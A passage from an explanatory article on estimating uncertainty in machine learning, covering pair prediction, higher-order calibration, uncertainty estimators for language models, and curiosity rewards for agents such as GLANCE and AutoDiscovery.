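The guarantees apply to a model that is calibrated on pairs, so that, for example, pairs it gives a 20 percent probability occur 20 percent of the time. Johnson and colleagues prove that for such a model, the variance equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the experts'. They also prove that the share of responses no expert would give is at most 1 minus the average confidence. A chatbot that answered only when its confidence was at least 0.95 would therefore give such responses at most 5 percent of the time. It could name a French city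 but would have to decline the question about the clockmaker.

The two training answers must also be independent. If one person supplied both and always named Lyon, the answers would match for a reason unrelated to the model's ignorance, and the model would seem not to know how people answer the question. The method treats the experts as the standard, so it cannot detect a mistake they all make.

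Johnson and colleagues show how to correct a badly calibrated model on yes-or-no questions. The method requires a separate set of questions with paired answers, but no assumptions about how the answers arise.

One can skip the special training and put an earlier answer into an ordinary model's prompt, but a change in the next answer is then harder to interpret, because ordinary text does not consist of independent pairs. A list of French cities rarely repeats a name, while people in a conversation often repeat a claim whether or not it is true. The theorems cover this shortcut only if the model's predictions happen to be calibrated for independent pairs.

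### Digits of pi and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with 19 million weights. The model learned to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement, which could give the digit, its spelling or whether it was even. Early digits came up more often in training, so the model learned many of them but not, for example, digit 2,506.

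If the model considered all ten possibilities for that digit equally likely, its confidence in a statement should equal the share of digits for which the statement is true:

| Statement about digit 2,506 | Share of digits for which it is true | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is even | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Its name has five letters | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| It is spelled S E V E N | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| It is the number six | 0.1 | 0.29 |

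The first three values fit well. The fourth suggests that the model favoured six or was imperfectly calibrated.

Across the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was generally slightly below the theorem's limit. But confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached about 10,000, usually because the first answer was malformed. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting answers whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction. With this filter, the model gave more answers and made fewer false statements than with filters based on an answer's probability or on how many sampled answers had the same meaning.

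They also compared pair prediction with ensembles on photographs that more than 50 people had labelled, so the true spread of labels was known. The best pair model estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014, but its error was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each picture. The pair model's estimate rose to 0.153 and its actual error to 0.150. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014, although its error rose to 0.148.

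In another test, a model learned to imitate experts who took shortcuts across a frozen lake and always knew which patch of ice was unsafe. The model's input showed the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation would have led the model to cross at random. Pair prediction gave low confidence to every route across the ice, and the filter kept only the routes that were always safe.

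### Why one answer per question is not enough

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-rays to explain why repeated answers are needed. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. But if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

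*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) makes the same point with drawings that can look like a vase or two faces. In its example, the variance due to ignorance is 0 if every drawing is evenly ambiguous, and 1/4 if the set mixes clear vases and clear faces that the classifier cannot tell apart.

A model given only one answer per question can estimate its total uncertainty, but it cannot separate noise from ignorance without further assumptions. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves this for models trained to predict pairs. Bayesian methods and ensembles make such assumptions about the generator, so their separation can be wrong if the assumptions are wrong.

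Ahdritz and colleagues extend pair prediction to any number of answers. Their model predicts a mixture of distributions. For the X-rays, it might predict that every scan has a 50 percent chance of needing a cast, or that half have a 100 percent chance and the other half have no chance. The model is higher-order calibrated if this mixture matches the actual mixture among all the inputs that receive the same prediction. Its noise estimate then equals the average true noise in that group, whatever process produced the data, but the estimate can still be wrong for a particular scan.

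Two answers per question are enough to estimate noise measured as variance, but entropy generally requires more. For yes-or-no questions, using k answers instead of the full distribution adds an error of at most 1/√k to the predicted mixture, so with 100 answers this part of the error is at most 0.1. The number of questions needed can grow as the number of possible answers raised to the power k. For pairs of answers (k = 2), that factor is 100 with ten possible labels and 100 million with 10,000 possible answers, which makes the method difficult to use on open-ended text.

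Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on the same collection of repeatedly labelled photographs. Noise estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two helped significantly. Images whose uncertainty was mostly ignorance showed objects from unusual angles or in close crops that people could still identify easily. Images whose uncertainty was mostly noise tended to be poor-quality pictures that people disagreed about.

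### Estimates from ordinary language models

Without pairs of answers, researchers often estimate a language model's uncertainty from its probabilities or the variety of its answers. This can work when every question has one right answer, because all the variety then comes from ignorance, but it can fail when questions are ambiguous. Grünefeld and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), by Tim Tomov and colleagues, for the finding that existing estimators become almost random once questions involve non-trivial noise.

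Grünefeld and colleagues tried to estimate ignorance from a single model by measuring how much small changes to its weights would alter the probability of its answer. Their ignorance estimate is ‖g‖², where g is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights. Their noise estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. For longer answers, they averaged over the tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time.

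They tested four language models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The scores below give the chance that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Measure | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.55 | 0.54 |
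| Entropy of sampled answers, not grouped | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Noise estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ignorance estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Noise and ignorance estimates combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the ignorance estimate is more useful when a model splits its probability between plausible answers than when it has memorised a wrong fact. A model that is confidently wrong about the clockmaker's birthplace may show little uncertainty of any kind. The best score on TruthfulQA was modest, and results varied considerably between models.

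The test also measures how well the estimates predict errors, not how well they separate ignorance from ambiguity. The noise estimate probably includes some ignorance. For the unknown coin, p(1 − p) gives the total variance, 1/4, although the noise is only 1/6. The two estimates also can't be compared directly, because the scale of the ignorance estimate is unknown.

*ProbabilityBench* (2026) evaluates models against exactly known uncertainties, and *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) rethinks how to estimate the noise from ambiguous questions.

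A chatbot can also ask the user what they mean. If a user asks who won the cup without saying which cup, several answers may be reasonable, but the user wants only one. Kirchhof and colleagues' argument about follow-up questions implies that this uncertainty is reducible as long as the chatbot can ask. Pair prediction would count it as noise, because seeing one expert's guess about which cup is meant doesn't help predict another's. The chatbot therefore also needs to recognise when a request is underspecified, so that it asks the user instead of choosing an answer or searching for more facts.

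### Whether language-model agents are curious

Language models can also act as agents that run programs, search the web or carry out experiments. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper with no experiments, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents currently explore by varying what they do rather than by seeking what they could learn. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions that it expects to improve them, and keeps what it has learned after the original observations leave its context (the text it can currently process). An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose what to investigate.

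Part of their case is that a deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so the same context always gives the same next-token probabilities. This alone does not rule out learning. The rule (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) for the unknown coin is also fixed, but its predictions improve as flips accumulate. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model can improve its predictions from observations in its context, but object that it does not choose actions for that purpose and loses the improvement when the observations leave the context.

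They also criticise curiosity rewards that depend only on the model's own text. One method, CDE, gives a bonus for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a response is under the model that wrote it. This bonus can encourage variety, but it does not measure learning about the environment, since a model could get it by naming unusual French cities.

Amayuelas and colleagues describe the noisy television problem, yet they accept prediction error as one measure of expected improvement, alongside information gain and learning progress. An agent could therefore satisfy this part of their definition while seeking out random events. One of their proposed tests would help expose such an agent, because watching random static would not lastingly reduce its error. The test requires that after the agent interacts with its environment, its error on new observations falls more than that of a control agent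 that did not receive the observations from that interaction.

### Rewarding wrong predictions about images

In *WHAT YOU THINK IS WHAT YOU SEE*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an agent called GLANCE that receives images and writes a prediction of what it will see next. A small network converts the agent's internal representation of this prediction into a vector of image features. A slowly changing copy of the agent's visual system converts the next image into a similar vector. The agent's intrinsic reward is proportional to the squared distance between the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1.

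Li and colleagues use this error as a proxy for ignorance, but their formula does not subtract the error caused by noise. Suppose a fair coin flip decides which of two images appears, and the images' feature vectors are at right angles. The best possible prediction lies halfway between the vectors and still has an average error of 0.59. The agent would keep receiving a reward for the flips unless its visual system learned to represent the two images more similarly.

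The training program also tries to stop the agent's curiosity from fading too soon. When the small network's error has stayed almost level for a set number of steps, the program resets that network to random weights, which raises the error again. Li and colleagues found that success rates rose after these resets. But the error can also level off because only noise remains, in which case a reset would renew the reward with nothing new to learn.

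The researchers tested GLANCE on five tasks, including box-pushing puzzles, navigation and robot-arm control. With detailed task rewards, adding curiosity raised the overall score from 0.81 to 0.86. With sparser rewards, it raised the score from 0.76 to 0.80 and success in the box-pushing puzzle from 61 to 74 percent. These results support using curiosity in those tasks, but they do not show that the curiosity reward can withstand noise. In one task, set on a frozen lake, the agent's instructions said it might slip sideways, but the researchers had switched slipping off. Switching it on would be a simple first test of the reward's robustness to noise.

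### Searching for surprising discoveries

AutoDiscovery, a system by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, looks for new findings in existing datasets. As Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, a language model gives its belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on the data. The system searches a tree of hypotheses, using the Bayesian surprise between the two beliefs as the reward. It chooses which questions to pursue in the datasets people supply.

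This reward is better suited than prediction error to excluding noise. A result that is unpredictable but irrelevant to the hypothesis should leave the belief unchanged and produce no reward. But this depends on how well the language model revises its beliefs. Suppose the model assigns a false hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and a chance pattern in the data produces a positive result. If the test detects 80 percent of true effects and gives false positives 5 percent of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.64, a surprise of 1.24 bits. If the model updates too strongly and raises it to 0.9, the reward is 2.54 bits, about twice as much.

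Even a system that updates correctly will reward some flukes, and a search that follows the largest rewards will tend to collect them. If 100 false hypotheses are put through a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate, about five will pass. Checking each result on fresh data would correct most of these mistakes, but the system would also need to remove the reward it had already given.

Amayuelas and colleagues present AutoDiscovery as an example of an agent whose actions depend on what it expects to learn, not as evidence that its reward resists noise. One could test that resistance directly by adding columns of random numbers to a dataset and measuring how much of the search is spent on them. If the model's beliefs respond properly to evidence, the search should soon move to other columns.
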